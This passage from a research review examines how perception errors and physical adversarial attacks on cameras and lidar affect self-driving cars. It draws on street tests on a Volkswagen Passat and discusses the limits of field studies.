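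The assumption of independence probably makes the vehicle look safer than it is. The simulation dropped each detection at random, so long gaps were rare. On a real road, misses tend to come in groups, so the same average detection rate could leave a gap long enough to matter.

Simulations can miss real failures for other reasons too. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta, 2026) tested image perturbations on a small camera-driven rover and in a simulation of it. When the simulation predicted a failure, the real rover failed 95 per cent of the time, but the simulation predicted only 67 per cent of the real failures.

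When Wang and colleagues designed stop-sign attacks that accounted for the whole vehicle, the violation rate rose by around 70 percentage points. The earlier attacks had failed partly because their designers hadn't considered the distances at which a missed sign matters, so their failure doesn't show that vehicles are safe from such attacks.

An attack on steering can be shorter than one that hides a stop sign, which has to last for the whole approach because one clear view of the sign can make the car brake. A lane detector's output affects steering continuously, so one correct view of the lane doesn't keep the car in it, and a consistent error for a second or two may be enough to make it leave the lane. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports a collision rate of 100 per cent for an attack on automated lane centring, even with safety features such as automatic emergency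 braking.

Detector scores can also be misleading in lane detection. Sato and Chen (2021), in *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, compared four types of lane detector. They found that the usual measures, accuracy and the F1 score (which combines missed and false detections), did not reflect how robust the detectors were when they steered a vehicle. Comparing several detectors comes closer than the Tesla study to isolating the effect of accuracy, but the four types also differ in how they represent a lane.

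### Camera and lidar failures on a real street

*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how perception errors affect a full-size vehicle. It reports tests of 72 perturbations on a Volkswagen Passat, 41 for the camera and 31 for lidar. The perturbations included rain, snow, blur, noise and missing data, but no attacks optimised to mislead the software.

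The car had two separate driving systems. One was an end-to-end neural network that steered by camera. The other was a modular system that grouped lidar points into objects and used a map to plan a path around them. For each system, Lambertenghi and colleagues first applied the perturbations to recorded data and measured how much the output changed. They then checked which perturbations the car's computers could generate fast enough. They added those to the live sensor data while the car drove at 20 kilometres per hour on a public street with bends and parked cars but no lane markings.

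Camera perturbations caused many kinds of failure. Sometimes the steering swung so wildly at the start that the test couldn't begin, and in other runs the car turned too little, turned too much or hit something. Lidar failures were mostly collisions. The table gives examples where the results on recorded data differ from the results in the drives. The offline effect is the mean squared change in the steering command for the camera, and the average share of the original detections that remained for lidar.

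| Perturbation | Offline effect | Result on the street |
|---|---|---|
| Camera: glass blur | 0.23 | Turned too sharply at the three strongest levels |
| Camera: raindrops | 0.80 | Finished at the strongest level |
| Lidar: random loss of points | 74% kept | Finished at the strongest level |
| Lidar: fewer laser beams | 75% kept | Collided at two of three levels |
| Lidar: impulse noise | 96% kept | Failed at all three levels |

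Across all the camera tests, the rank correlation between offline error and failure rate was 0.56, and none of the five most harmful cases offline were among the five most harmful on the street. For lidar, the correlation between lost detections and failure rate was 0.40, and two cases were in the top five on both measures.

An average error over recorded images doesn't show when the errors occur or what the car does next. One change to the colours of the camera image had a mean squared error of at most 0.03, but at one moment it changed the steering command by a sixth of a turn of the wheel. Failures also clustered at particular places on the route, such as the bends in the middle, and an error that causes a failure there might do no harm on a straight section.

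In the lidar tests, parked cars briefly disappeared from the detections. Lambertenghi and colleagues think these gaps caused many of the collisions, either directly or by making the planned path unstable. The software detected at least 94 per cent of the vehicles within 5 metres in every successful lidar run for which they report this figure, but the average doesn't show how long each gap lasted. In the stop-sign simulation, by contrast, the tracker made up for missed detections.

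The paper attributes the difference between camera and lidar failures to both the sensors and the software. The experiment can't separate the two, because it used the camera only with the end-to-end network and the lidar only with the modular system. Finding out whether cameras themselves cause more varied failures would require testing a modular camera system on the same street.

### Training on perturbed images

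Lambertenghi and colleagues also compared two versions of the same network on a real vehicle, which few studies have done. They fine-tuned the camera network on its original training images plus one randomly perturbed copy of each. This resembles adversarial training but does not search for the most harmful perturbation.

Each network drove the full route three times in each of five conditions. The original network completed all three drives in normal conditions and one of three on wet ground, but none with mud on the windscreen, raindrops or glare from the sun. The fine-tuned network completed all 15 drives.

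It also drove better in normal conditions. Its average distance from the reference path was 14 per cent smaller, and the average change between successive steering commands was 31 per cent smaller. Robustness and ordinary performance improved together, which is evidence against an unavoidable trade-off between them for this network and these disturbances. Lambertenghi and colleagues say that the offline results improved too, but give no figures.

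The cause of the improvement is less certain. Fine-tuning also doubled the network's training images, and it may have helped simply because the network trained for longer. A third network, fine-tuned for just as long on more unperturbed images, would show how much the perturbations contributed. Both networks also drove on the street where they were trained, though in a different season. Three drives per condition are enough to show the large difference in glare and mud, but the smaller difference in normal conditions could be partly due to chance.

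### Why field studies rarely isolate accuracy

A single successful attack proves that a system is vulnerable in the conditions of the test. To show that accuracy caused the vulnerability, researchers would also have to attack a less accurate version of the same system in the same way. They usually can't make such a version from commercial software. Tesla's detector was closed, so Jing and colleagues had to reverse engineer the software just to find its input and output images. Baidu released its fusion filter only as a compiled program, so Shen and colleagues could change its input but not its design.

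The choice of targets creates another problem. Shen and colleagues concentrated on the Baidu filter partly because its accuracy was closer to what a self-driving car needs than that of the public alternatives. Researchers have good reason to attack the best systems, since those are the ones people may use. But published attacks will then mostly concern accurate systems, whether or not accuracy makes a system easier to attack.

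The age of the software limits what these studies can show about cars in 2026. The Tesla results apply to a 2018 version and the Baidu results to one from 2020 or earlier, and both companies could have changed their systems since. The Passat tests are recent, but their camera network follows a 2016 design, and their lidar system finds objects by grouping nearby points, without a trained network. These tests are better evidence of how perception errors affect a moving car than of how robust a current commercial system is.

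Some useful comparisons wouldn't need a new vehicle. With access to a lane detector's confidence scores, researchers could raise its threshold in steps and measure how many worn lane lines it misses and how many false markings it accepts. If accuracy on ordinary roads fell as resistance to false markings rose, that would support Jing and colleagues' explanation. For the fusion filter, researchers could vary the lidar's true error and its reported uncertainty separately to measure how much of the vulnerability comes from inaccurate positions and how much from the weight the filter gives them.
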